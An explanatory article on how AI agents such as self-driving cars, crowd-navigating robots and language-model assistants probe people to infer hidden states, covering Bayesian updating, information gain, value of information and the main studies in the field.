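# How AI agents probe people to learn what they want or will do

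## What counts as probing a person

Probing a person means doing something to them, or asking them something, in order to learn from the reaction. AI agents probe people in traffic, in conversation and on websites. In a standard example, a self-driving car needs to move into the next lane, where a human driver is travelling level with it. Some drivers brake to let another car in and some never do, and they look alike from outside. So the car edges towards the line and monitors how the driver reacts. It moves over if a gap opens, and returns to the middle of its own lane if the driver holds speed. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that arrives at manoeuvres like this one without anyone scripting them.

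A probe is an action that an agent chooses at least partly because a person's reaction will reveal something about that person. Actions here include steering, speaking, asking a question, setting a price, and keeping quiet when the agent could have spoken. Learning about the person need not be the only reason for the action, since most probes also serve another purpose. The edging car, for example, also gets closer to its destination. Asking a passer-by for the time doesn't count as a probe, because the asker is trying to learn the time and not something about the passer-by.

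"Probing" is an old term in control engineering, the study of how to steer machines and processes. According to *Sequential learning and control* (2023), when a controller does not fully understand a system, its input should have both a "directing" effect, which moves the system towards the goal, and a "probing" effect, which exposes how the system works. In cognitive science, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) used the video game Tetris to draw a similar distinction in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*. A player may slide a falling piece to one side and back again, which leaves the game as it was but teaches the player something. They called such moves epistemic and moves towards the goal pragmatic, and sorted actions by their primary function. This works less well for driving than for Tetris, because one turn of the wheel often serves both purposes and neither is clearly the main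 one.

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the distinction to agents built on language models and uses "probing" more narrowly. It defines a clarifying question as one that acquires evidence the agent lacks, and a probe as something that creates a response that did not exist before. This boundary is hard to draw with people. Someone who has never thought about whether they prefer an aisle seat may have no answer until asked, so it makes more sense to count questions as probes too.

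### From a reaction to a belief

The driver's willingness to give way is a hidden state: something about a person that the agent cannot observe directly. Goals, preferences and attentiveness are others. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible hidden states, and Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising them after a reaction. Multiply the old probability of each state by how likely the reaction was if that state were the true one, then rescale so that the results add up to 1:

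new belief(state) ∝ old belief(state) × P(reaction | state, action)

In an invented example, the car starts with a 50% probability that the driver is the yielding kind. Yielding drivers slow down for a nudge 90% of the time, while others slow down 20% of the time for unrelated reasons. In 100 such encounters, 45 yielding drivers and 10 others slow down. So if this driver slows down, the probability that they are the yielding kind rises to 45 out of 55, or 82%. If they don't, it falls to 5 out of 45, or 11%.

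Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is, in bits. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible state. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain belief has an entropy of 0. The 82% belief has an entropy of 0.68 bits and the 11% belief has 0.50. Weighting those by how often each reaction occurs gives an average of 0.60 bits after the nudge. The nudge's information gain is the expected reduction in the car's uncertainty, about 0.40 bits.

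If the car stays in the middle of its lane, both kinds of driver carry on as before, so the two likelihoods match, the belief stays at 50/50, and the information gain is zero. A nudge would be just as uninformative if both kinds of driver reacted to it in the same way. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts how control engineers took up the idea of probing from A. A. Feldbaum, who called it part of "dual control", and then asked when probing has no benefit. They arrived at a similar condition, that probing has no benefit when no action can change how uncertain the controller will be afterwards.

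The likelihood of a person's response depends on the agent's own action, which is easy to overlook. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a partly automated car that approaches roadworks while its driver watches a film. The driver looks at the blocked lane, either spontaneously or because the car has just told him to look up. The gaze is the same in both cases, but a prompted glance may be mere compliance, so an agent that leaves its prompt out of the likelihood will overestimate the driver's readiness.

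Probing usually has an immediate drawback, even if it is only a little lost time or a narrower gap between cars. Exploration means choosing an option to learn about it when another currently looks better. Sadigh and colleagues' planner scores each manoeuvre on both information gain and the driving task, and the researchers set the weight between the two by trial and error. Whether the learning justifies the drawback depends on the value of information, which is how much the agent's later decision should improve because of what it learns.

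### Watching, pushing, and finding out by accident

Passive inference is learning about a person from behaviour the agent did nothing to cause. Much of the research on inferring human intentions is passive in this sense. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes inverse reinforcement learning as a method in which a passive observer infers what people are trying to achieve from recorded demonstrations of what they do.

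Passive inference has the advantage of leaving people alone, but they may never do anything that reveals what the agent needs to know. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second but was following an automated car at 20. After the car had watched for 50 seconds, its most probable estimate of the driver's preferred speed was 19.86, close to its own speed, because nothing had prompted the driver to show a wish to go faster. When the car spent half its time on manoeuvres meant to provoke a reaction, the estimate reached 23.56. The driver was a formula, so the difference is better evidence of why passive inference can fail than of how well probing would work on real roads.

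Wang and colleagues distinguish probing from the influence that follows it. Once their car has its estimate, it slows down in front of a fast driver to make the driver change lanes. This braking is influence because its only purpose is the lane change. Dragan describes a gentler case, in which a robot arm holds out an object at an angle that makes the most comfortable grip also a good one for setting the object down afterwards. The arm changes what the person does without testing them. Sadigh and colleagues' car, however, is probing when it brakes in front of a human driver to see whether the driver is paying attention. The same movement could therefore be probing or influence, depending on its purpose.

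Some actions reveal information about a person by accident. If a car leaves the motorway at its exit and the driver behind speeds up to fill the gap, the car has evidence that this driver was in a hurry. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) uses a definition from control theory under which an input has a "dual control effect" if it has some chance of changing the agent's uncertainty about a hidden state. Nearly everything a car does near other people would meet that definition, so it is too broad to define a probe. Whether an action counts as a probe must also depend on why the agent chose it.

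That reason need not appear in the agent's stated objective. Hu and Fisac's planner has no term that rewards learning, and its objective measures only driving performance. But because it plans several steps ahead, it chooses informative actions when better beliefs would lead to better manoeuvres later, and only as far as the driving benefits. Those actions are still probes, so the lack of an explicit reward for learning doesn't show that an agent never probes.

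### Would it still do this if it already knew?

An action is a probe if the agent would not take it if it already knew the answer. The car hovering by the line was probing, because it would have moved straight over if it knew the driver would give way, and waited for another gap if it knew the driver would not. The car that took its exit was not probing, because it would have done so whether or not the driver behind was in a hurry, and what it learned was a by-product.

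The test is a special case of the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024). In that paper, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect. Under the same definition, an agent is probing when the outcome it intends is learning the hidden state. The definition concerns how the agent's choices would change if circumstances did, so it doesn't require the agent to have an inner life. When the agent is software, those changes can often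 be tested.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to applying the test. Human persuaders and OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had to talk a target into backing one of three policy proposals. The target was a program that answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. In some games the persuader could see from the start what the target knew and valued, and in others the persuader had to find out. Human persuaders asked 6.1 questions per game when they had to find out and 3.4 when they could already see this information, while the number of facts they disclosed hardly changed, from 2.5 to 2.4. This suggests that the questions they dropped were probes and the disclosures were not. The drop in questions was smaller for o3, from 4.7 to 3.3.

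People still asked an average of 3.4 questions a game when they could already see the answers. They may have asked some of these out of politeness or habit, or to lead the target towards a thought, but the question counts don't distinguish between these reasons.

The plain wording of the test leads to two kinds of error, one of which is mistaking caution for probing. A car that cannot tell whether the driver behind is attentive leaves some extra room. If it knew, it would leave either less room or more, so the test wrongly counts the in-between distance as a probe. The stricter form that follows from Ward and colleagues' definition avoids this error by supposing that the car will learn the answer in a second whatever it does. During that second, leaving extra room would still make sense, but edging over to test the driver would not.

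The opposite error occurs when an action has several reasons behind it. An assistant asks "Shall I book the 9.40?" both to learn which train the person wants and to get permission to spend their money. It would still ask if it already knew the preference. Ward and colleagues give a similar example in which Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and no one of these reasons would be enough alone. They define the intended outcomes as all the members of a smallest set that would make the gift pointless if those outcomes happened anyway. In the booking case, we can therefore conclude little from the fact that the assistant would still ask until we also remove the need for permission.

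### Open or covert, asked or done

An open probe is one the person can recognise as a probe. A covert probe looks like ordinary behaviour or service. Both kinds can use words or actions, though questions are often open and actions are often covert. A clarifying question is easy to recognise as a probe, while a car's drift towards the line looks like ordinary driving. But a robot that holds out two tools and waits to see which one the mechanic takes is probing openly without words. A spoken or written probe can also be covert. *Power of Words* (2025) describes a chatbot that makes a false statement about the user, who corrects it and so reveals the true detail without being asked.

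Dragan points out that people simplify and exaggerate their behavior when they know a robot is learning from them, as a gymnastics coach does when showing a move to a beginner. An agent can learn more by probing openly than covertly if it accounts for this, but it will misjudge the person if it treats this behavior as normal.

The edging car probes one driver and uses the result on the same driver a moment later. An online shop that runs an A/B test, showing two versions of a page to randomly chosen halves of its visitors, is probing a population. It compares averages and may never use what any particular visitor did. The purpose here is the company's, since the software only serves each visitor the randomly assigned page. The test is therefore whether the company would still split its visitors if it already had the result.

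It also matters whom the answer serves. Most assistants ask questions to help the person who replies, but *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) describes information elicitation agents, which question people on behalf of an institution such as a court or a newspaper. To train these agents, De Lima and Yang assembled 2,281 transcripts of people questioning people, mostly oral histories and judicial proceedings. The hidden state is whatever the respondent knows, thinks or prefers, and the institution's aims determine what is worth uncovering. The driver next to the edging car is even further removed because they are a bystander, meaning someone the agent affects who is neither its user nor its operator. The same question can also serve different parties. If a shop asks "How much do you usually spend on shoes?", it can use the answer to narrow the list for the shopper or to set the price to its own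 advantage.

### Hard cases

An observer may not be able to tell the purpose of an action from how it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a deep bow, which might be a mark of respect, a response to indigestion or a search for a contact lens. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about software agents, whose purpose is not apparent from their visible actions.

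Suppose a shop shows a random tenth of its customers a price of €12 and the rest €10, only to see who pays. One test for a probe is whether the shop would act the same way if it already knew what each customer would pay. Applied to a single sale, this test can miss the probe, because a shop that knew a customer would pay €12 would show that customer €12 anyway. For a population, the test should therefore be applied to the rule that decides who sees which price. A shop with full knowledge would show the higher price to customers willing to pay it and the lower price to the rest, so it would have no use for a random draw. Nobody has to guess at the shop's motives, since drawing prices at random has hardly any purpose except learning. The probe is covert and benefits the shop.

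A tutor who asks "What is seven times eight?" to find out whether a pupil knows the answer passes the test, even though she knows the answer herself. The hidden state is whether the pupil knows it, and if she were sure the pupil had mastered the table, she would move on. A tutor who asks the same question for practice would ask it even if she were sure. When used for diagnosis, the question is an open probe for the pupil's benefit.

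Silence counts as probing when the agent chooses it. An interviewer is probing if she lets a pause run on so that the other person will fill it, but not if she has simply lost her place. In Feng's roadworks example, the car could say nothing for a few seconds to see whether the driver looks up unprompted, which would be better evidence of alertness than a glance on request. Feng wants researchers to record when an agent chose silence as well as everything it said; otherwise a deliberate wait looks the same as an idle one.

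When a shop assistant asks "Can I help you?", it is usually a greeting. She would say it even if she could tell that a customer had only come in to get out of the rain. The question becomes a probe when she asks it only of people whose intentions she cannot tell, and uses the reply to decide what to do next. The same is true of a chat window that opens only for visitors whose plans the shop's software cannot predict, however friendly its opening phrase.

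The low first offer is the hardest to classify because it both pushes the final price down and shows, through the other side's response, how low they might go. Either might be reason enough to make it. A buyer who already knew the seller's lowest acceptable price would probably still open low, so asking whether the buyer would make a low offer anyway doesn't settle whether it is a probe. But the knowledge might change the amount. An uninformed buyer may offer half the asking price to see whether the seller dismisses it or hesitates, while an informed buyer would choose whatever amount would lower the final price most. We can only guess how much a human buyer meant the offer as a probe, but we can run a software buyer through the same negotiation twice, with and without the seller's lowest price, and compare its opening offers.

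## Probing by physical action: cars and robots

To choose a probe, a car must predict how people would react to each movement it could make. Sadigh and colleagues modeled a driver as someone who picks the actions that score best on a weighted list of priorities, such as keeping up speed, staying near the middle of the lane and not hitting anything. They estimated the weights for a generic driver by applying inverse reinforcement learning to drives recorded in a simulator. They then adjusted the weight on avoiding collisions by hand, making it high for an "attentive" driver and lower for a "distracted" one.

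### From driver models to a manoeuvre

For each manoeuvre under consideration, the planner computes what each model driver would do in reply. As a simplification, it assumes that the driver knows the car's next few moves in advance and responds to them as well as possible. Responses that would score worse for the driver get exponentially lower probabilities:

P(response | situation, manoeuvre, driver type) ∝ exp(driver's score for that response)

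After the real driver reacts, the car uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule to update its belief about the driver's type.

To choose between manoeuvres, the planner gives each one a score:

H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_goal

The first two terms give the information gain, with b_t as the belief before the reaction and b_{t+1} as the belief after it. The term r_goal measures how well the car is driving, including avoiding collisions, and λ sets its weight. Since the car doesn't know which reaction it will get, it averages the score over the driver types, weighted by its current belief. It plans by model predictive control, which means it searches for the best sequence of movements over a short horizon but carries out only the first. Then it observes the driver, updates its belief and plans again.

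A perfect planner would probe without a separate reward for information. It would consider every sequence of actions and reactions, along with the belief each would produce, and probe whenever learning early led to better results later. This kind of planning problem, in which part of the situation is hidden, is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A car cannot solve it in the time it has, because the number of branches multiplies with every step and positions and speeds vary continuously. Many earlier planners acted on their current estimate of the person and corrected it as they went, which gave them no incentive to probe. Sadigh and colleagues added that incentive by rewarding information directly. They claim that their method produces better estimates of the driver, not that it solves the full POMDP better.

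The λ term also affects safety. If λ were zero, the car would make whatever movement best distinguished the two kinds of driver, which might mean driving straight at someone. Sadigh and colleagues kept the driving term so that the car would still avoid collisions while it probed. But λ only weights good driving against information, so a sufficiently informative manoeuvre can outweigh some danger, which a hard safety limit would not allow.

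### A worked example

Suppose a car estimates a 50% chance that the driver beside it is attentive. If the car edges over, attentive drivers brake 90% of the time and distracted drivers 20% of the time. These odds match the earlier lane example, so edging over yields about 0.40 bits of information here too. If the car waits, attentive drivers brake 55% of the time and distracted drivers 45%, for reasons unrelated to the car. Seeing the driver brake would then raise the car's estimate only to 55%, and seeing no braking would lower it to 45%. Either estimate has an entropy of 0.993 bits, down from 1 bit, so waiting yields only about 0.007 bits.

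Now add the driving term, again with invented numbers. Edging over costs 0.1 points beside an attentive driver and 0.9 beside a distracted one, because the distracted driver may not leave room. Waiting costs 0.1 points in lost time. With λ at 0.5, the scores are:

| Belief that the driver is attentive | Information from edging over (bits) | Expected driving cost of edging over | Score for edging over | Score for waiting |
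|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, at the start | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| 82%, after the driver brakes | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| 11%, after the driver does not brake | 0.16 | 0.81 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

The car therefore starts by edging over. If the driver brakes, it continues. If the driver doesn't brake, the same movement incurs a larger penalty and yields less information, so the car stops, although nobody wrote a rule for stopping. With λ at 2, the car would never have started, because edging over would score −0.60 and waiting −0.19. The choice flips when λ is close to 1, so the designers have to decide whether to set λ above or below that value.

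This kind of probe is most dangerous with distracted drivers, the ones it is meant to identify. In 100 such encounters, 50 of the drivers are distracted, and 40 of those don't brake as the car moves towards them. Backing off protects them only if the car still has room when it detects that they aren't reacting.

### Eight drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in three scenarios. In the first, on a motorway, the car nudged into the lane of a human driver travelling alongside. In the second, also on a motorway, it braked slightly in front of the driver behind it. In the third, it inched forward at an intersection to see whether the other driver would slow down. For comparison, they ran a passive version of the car, which had no information term and updated its belief from whatever the driver happened to do.

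They then recruited eight people aged 21 to 26, all with at least two years of driving experience, to drive in a 2D simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person encountered both versions of the car, sometimes while watching the road and sometimes while playing a game on a mobile phone. The probing car identified their state better than the passive car, giving a higher probability of attentiveness when people were attentive and a lower one when they were distracted.

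The car also adjusted its probes to what it found. When drivers were distracted, it moved back into its own lane in the first scenario and braked less in the second. At the intersection it stopped, and even reversed to make space.

The study is reasonable evidence that real people can behave enough like the model drivers for the method to work. This wasn't guaranteed, because the researchers had set the difference between the two models by hand. Eight people is a small sample, but each of them drove with both versions of the car, so differences between individuals can't explain the result. The extremely strong results of the statistical tests should add little confidence, because the analysis included time as a factor and seems to have drawn many readings from each drive. More readings from the same eight people don't show how anyone else would react.

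Older drivers might react more slowly, and nobody in a simulator risks injury. The phone game also produced a fairly clear-cut distraction, which may be easier to detect than tiredness or a wandering mind. The study measured how well the car identified the driver's state, which isn't the same as driving better. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues later reported in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018) that probing also improved efficiency.

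Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed, and noted that people might not always react well to it. They also assumed that a driver's state stays fixed during the encounter, but acknowledged that a probe could make a defensive driver more aggressive.

More recent simulator work supports the premise that drivers respond to what an automated car does. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people drove significantly differently depending on whether the automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. This also suggests that probing may be difficult, because a driver model fitted to encounters with one style of car may be inaccurate for people facing another.

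### Probing only when it helps

The weight λ is hard to set because no single value suits every situation. Hu and Fisac avoided it by approximating the full planning problem. Their planner builds a tree of possible futures, covering what the car might do, how a few sampled kinds of driver might respond and how the car's estimate of the driver would then change. To keep the tree small, the planner assumes the car learns about the driver only in the first few steps.

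In simulation, Hu and Fisac compared this planner with one that had an explicit information term like that of Sadigh and colleagues, running 100 trials for each setting of each planner. Both could keep collision rates low, but the one with the explicit term consistently performed worse on the driving task. In one trial, a planner that didn't probe was stuck behind a human driver for the full 10 seconds because it never discovered that the driver would make room. Hu and Fisac's planner overtook the same driver in 6 seconds.

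These results are better for comparing planners than for judging road safety. Hu and Fisac report that their planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even at its least cautious settings, but a rate near that would be disastrous in traffic. The planner was also slow, taking an average of 0.48 seconds on a desktop computer to plan each 0.2-second step with one other person present, and about 4 seconds with three.

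In *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018) kept an explicit bonus for learning but reduced it wherever a careful human driver would be unlikely to probe. To identify those situations, one experimenter drove the "robot" car carefully through 160 encounters with 10 participants. The planner multiplied its bonus by a number between 0 and 1 that depended on how often the experimenter had taken the same action in a similar situation.

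They then ran 200 simulations in each of six scenarios, using driver models built from the participants' recordings. They counted a near-miss when the cars would have collided within a second at their current speeds. When the cars had plenty of room or the robot car was moving slowly, probing saved time and caused almost no near-misses. When the cars started close together and the robot car was moving fast, the unguided car had significantly more near-misses than the guided one. In the intersection scenario, the unguided car's near-miss rate exceeded 35%, which Chen and colleagues took from a 1972 study as a figure for everyday traffic.

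Participants also said they felt unsafe when the robot car changed lanes very close to them. There is little direct evidence on how people feel about physical probes, but this finding suggests that distance matters a lot.

A planner must also decide when to stop probing. In their study of a following driver's preferred speed, Wang and colleagues alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing until the belief barely changed. Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026), in *When to Probe and When to Act*, instead designed an objective in which the incentive to probe fades on its own. They define a quantity called clarity:

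β = 1 / (1 + variance)

The variance measures how uncertain the car is about the driver's characteristic, such as aggressiveness. The planner incurs a penalty proportional to 1 − β, where β is the clarity, and this penalty shrinks towards zero as the car becomes more certain. Apart from errors in the solver, the driving performance the car gives up for information provably never exceeds this penalty. If the variance falls from 1 to 0.25, for example, clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the limit on this loss falls by 60%. The car's uncertainty also controls the safety margin, so the car keeps further away from drivers it has little information about.

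They tested each planner on 500 simulated lane merges and 500 intersection crossings. The new planner crashed in 6 merges and 7 crossings, compared with 15 and 16 for their own implementation of Sadigh and colleagues' approach. Hu and Fisac's planner crashed 8 times in each scenario, so the new planner's lead over it could easily be chance.

Further simulations with parts of the planner removed help to show what probing contributes. A version that probed without adjusting its safety margin crashed in 2.1% of runs, while the full planner crashed in 0.9%. A version with fixed margins learned the least about the driver and had the lowest crash rate, 0.5%. But it took an average of 7.9 seconds, against 5.6 for the full planner, and completed fewer of its manoeuvres successfully. In these tests, a car that simply kept its distance was at least as safe, so the case for probing is that it helps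 the car get through traffic without long delays.

Other planners use probes that also influence people. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), by Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, describes probes that reduce uncertainty and also "gently bias human decisions toward cooperative outcomes". The added influence makes the person's reaction harder to interpret, for the same reason as the prompted glance in Feng's roadworks example.

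### Probing a crowd

*Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the information-gain objective to a robot moving among many people at once. The hidden state here is personality, described by three psychological scales: psychoticism, extraversion and neuroticism. The researchers trained a neural network to predict how someone with given scores would walk, including how readily that person would avoid others. The robot samples possible paths, predicts how everyone nearby would respond to each one, and adds up the expected information gain. It also tries to avoid collisions and to keep exploring the area.

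Using a trained network is much faster than solving a separate optimisation problem for each person. Ji and colleagues report that their robot needed 0.46 seconds to plan a step among 30 people, while the earlier driving method needed about 0.3 seconds for one person. The robot also chooses for itself whom to approach. It heads for new people because it has little to learn from those whose personality it has already estimated with confidence.

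In simulation, probing reduced the error in the robot's personality estimates by 29.2% on average and its remaining uncertainty by 79.9%. With a single person on a ring-shaped path, the probing robot ended up with about one-eightieth of the passive robot's uncertainty but about half its error. Using information gain as an objective is risky because it rewards the robot for becoming more confident, and confidence is a good guide to accuracy only if the robot's model of human behaviour is right. When Ji and colleagues had the simulated people follow a different walking model from the one the robot used for its predictions, the robot overestimated how aggressive people with average personalities were.

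The benefit also depended on how crowded the space was. With 100 people on the ring, the passive robot did nearly as well because people constantly got in each other's way, which revealed how they reacted.

Ji and colleagues then asked 20 adults to steer a dot through a crowd of other dots on a computer screen. One of those dots was the robot, but the participants did not know that a robot might be present, so its probes were covert. The robot's estimates correlated moderately (0.47) with the results of a personality questionnaire. It sorted 14 of the 20 people (70%) correctly into two broad types. Always guessing the more common type would have sorted 11 correctly.

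Afterwards, 80% of the participants said they had not noticed any unacceptable behaviour. This is weak evidence that people accept being probed, because the question covered all the dots, most of which weren't probing anyone, and the researchers had already made the robot less likely to interact. A dot that comes too close on a screen is also much less unsettling than a machine doing the same in a corridor.

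A smaller study compared seven autistic participants aged 9 to 20 with eight non-autistic participants aged 10 to 16. To keep participants comfortable, the robot gave less weight to gathering information the longer it stayed near them, and slowly raised that weight again after moving away. Its estimates were more extreme for the autistic group, which Ji and colleagues attribute to more repetitive movement. But the groups also differed in sex and intelligence test scores, and the one non-autistic participant with extreme estimates had the lowest test score in that group. The study is far too small to separate these explanations, and the researchers call it preliminary.

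### Leading people to a revealing choice

A robot can also learn about someone without provoking a reaction, by arranging the situation so that the person's own next step reveals their goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call such a situation a critical decision point. It is a state in which two or more plausible strategies would have the person do different things next. They measure how revealing a state is by comparing every pair of possible goals:

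M(s, H) = Σ D(π_i, π_j), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

Here s is the current state, H is the history of the interaction if the robot has access to it, and π_i gives the probabilities of the person's next action if their goal is i. D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold. If the person would turn right whatever their goal, M is zero and the robot learns nothing about their goal by watching them turn right.

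M measures how much the next action differs from goal to goal. Unlike information gain, it doesn't depend on the probability the robot assigns to each goal. The robot plans several turns ahead and chooses actions that help with the task and lead to states that reveal more about the goal.

Ghose and colleagues first tried this in a simulated kitchen, where a person and a robot take turns to prepare one of 30 meals. Only the person knows which meal it is. Many recipes begin the same way, so the robot does jobs that would be useful for several of them, such as fetching a spoon or collecting water. As the shared jobs run out, the person has to do something more specific to the meal. For example, once all the ingredients common to a salad and a stew are on the counter, putting the kale in the bowl suggests salad, and putting it in the pan suggests stew.

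A meal took an average of 18.7 steps if neither side wasted any. With the new method, the pair needed an average of only 0.70 extra steps. They needed 7.02 extra steps with an information-gain planner adapted from Sadigh and colleagues, and 11.0 with Bayesian Delegation, which infers the person's goal from their actions but doesn't steer them towards choices that would reveal it. With a version of the new method that ignored the history of the interaction, they needed 9.46, so the method relied heavily on remembering earlier steps.

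The information-gain planner did badly because it often took actions that were too specific too early, such as fetching an onion when the person was making a smoothie. Part of the gap comes from the rule that neither side could wait. A robot that didn't know what to do had to act anyway, and choosing an action useful for many recipes was a good way to avoid mistakes. The simulated person also never made an error or changed their mind, and the robot had a complete list of the possible meals. The result is good evidence that maximising information gain can be a poor strategy when goals share many steps, but it doesn't show that the new method would do better in traffic.

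Ghose and colleagues also prepared two meals with a real robot arm, with one of the researchers acting as the human partner. Their method needed one extra step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, compared with seven and eight for the information-gain planner. Because the test covered only two meals and the partner knew its purpose, it mainly shows that the method can run on a physical robot.

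Their other test was a game of hide-and-seek, in which the person had a reason to conceal their plan. A robot seeker knew the six to eight routes the hider might be following, but not which one. It calculated in advance where those routes diverged. The seeker showed itself so that the hider would flee towards one of these places, then moved out of view. Thinking the danger had passed, the hider returned to its route, and the turn it took showed the seeker which route that was.

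In four simulated environments, with 20 games per experiment, this seeker caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random or one that only tried to get closer. Ghose and colleagues then repeated the game in a laboratory with small wheeled robots, with a researcher steering the hider along set routes. Their seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, 39 fewer than the random seeker and 24 fewer than the one that tried to get closer.

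The trick depends on the hider going back to its original route after escaping. The simulated hiders did so by design, but a person who suspected a trap could choose another route or deliberately take a misleading turn. The kitchen partner has no reason to mislead the robot, because the robot can help more if it identifies the meal sooner.

### Evidence from public roads

None of these experiments took place on a public road, and there is little evidence on whether commercial driverless cars edge forward to test other drivers. Sadigh wrote in an overview article, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, that the industry commonly treats people as external disturbances, like moving obstacles. A car designed this way would predict what people will do and keep out of their way, with no reason to test them. But this is a general remark by a researcher proposing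 a different approach, and the newest work the article cites is from 2019, so it doesn't show what companies' software does now.

Footage of a driverless car creeping into an intersection wouldn't show whether the car was probing another driver, since it might be trying to see past a parked van or signaling that it is about to go. To find out, someone would have to rerun the car's planner with the other driver's intentions already filled in and check whether the car still creeps forward.

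## Choosing which questions to ask

An assistant can ask people what it needs to know, but it can't ask about everything. A request to book a flight leaves open the airline, the time of day, the seat and how much extra a shorter journey is worth. Each question takes time to answer, so the assistant needs to estimate how much the traveller's answer would improve what it does next.

### What an answer is worth

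Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the standard calculation for agents built on language models. If the agent acts now, the best result it can expect is

V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

Here b(θ) is the probability that the agent assigns to the hidden state θ, and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be for the person if θ were the true state. The agent averages over the possible states for each action and takes the action with the highest average. The value of information of a question q is

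VoI(q) = Σ_y P(y | q, b) × V(b_y) − V(b)

where y is a possible answer and b_y is the agent's belief after hearing it. This is the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now. The agent should ask when the result exceeds the cost of asking. That cost stands for the person's time and attention, which is hard to price, especially when several agents share one person.

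Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a traveller prefers the morning flight to the evening one. The right flight is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. Booking the morning flight now is worth 7 points on average. If the traveller gives a reliable answer, the assistant always books the right flight and gets 10, so the question is worth 3. At 95% certainty, booking now is worth 9.5 and the question only 0.5. If asking takes away 1 point, the assistant should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second.

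A question's value depends on the stakes as much as the uncertainty. If the right flight were worth 100 points, the question would be worth 5 points even at 95% certainty. Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games that had the same penalty per question but awarded 1 point for naming the right animal and 10 for naming the right disease. In the disease game, their agent kept asking for several rounds after an agent with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped.

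Unreliable answers are less useful, and some don't help at all. If the traveller replies in a hurry and is right only 70% of the time, an answer of "evening" makes the two flights equally likely, and an answer of "morning" makes the morning flight even more likely. Booking the morning flight is at least as good as booking the evening one after either answer, so the assistant gains nothing by asking, even though the answer provides about 0.10 bits of information.

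Apart from the burden of asking, the value of information cannot be negative, because an agent can always ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for questions that change only what the agent knows. The result may not hold if the question also changes what the person wants.

### A full bit that is worth nothing

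Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the traveller likes window or aisle seats. Asking would yield 1 bit of information, more than the 0.88 bits from asking about the flight at 70% certainty. But neither airline assigns seats until check-in, so the assistant would make the same booking either way. An agent that ranks questions by information gain would ask about the seat first, even though that question is worth 0 and the flight question is worth 3.

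*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change what the agent believes, what it is permitted to do, or the value of its later actions. Permission is included because an agent also uses some questions, such as "Shall I book the 9.40?", to get approval.

A question can also be relevant but not worth asking, because the answer wouldn't change what the agent does. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes four people choosing one of four apartments. They pick the apartment whose lowest ranking from any of them is highest. Apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it below third. In each of two versions of the task, the agent is missing one comparison by the same resident. In the first, it doesn't know whether the resident prefers apartment 3 to apartment 1, but apartment 1 wins either way, so the agent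 should go ahead without asking. In the second, it doesn't know whether the resident prefers apartment 1 to apartment 2, and it should ask because the answer decides which of those two wins.

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) reports an experiment in which an agent wrote product descriptions for a simulated user with hidden preferences about tone, length and format. Each preference had two equally likely options, so the agent started with one bit of uncertainty about each. An automatic check tested the text for format, length and required product features but ignored tone, so asking about tone reduced uncertainty without improving the result. The best policy found gave format the most weight and tone the least, and asked at most two questions. It passed 9 of 24 new tasks, compared with 1 when the agent asked nothing. Dutta and colleagues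 chose those weights by hand, whereas a value-of-information calculation would have given tone a weight of zero.

Dutta and colleagues prove that value of information equals information gain in one case: when the agent's final decision is to state its probabilities, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Information gain is therefore the right goal for an agent whose only job is to forecast the person, but most assistants have a different job.

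An agent rewarded for information gain will generally ask more questions than an agent rewarded for good decisions, because there is always more to learn about a person, but further answers often stop affecting a decision quite early. High stakes can reverse this, as in the disease game, where a small remaining doubt justified more questions.

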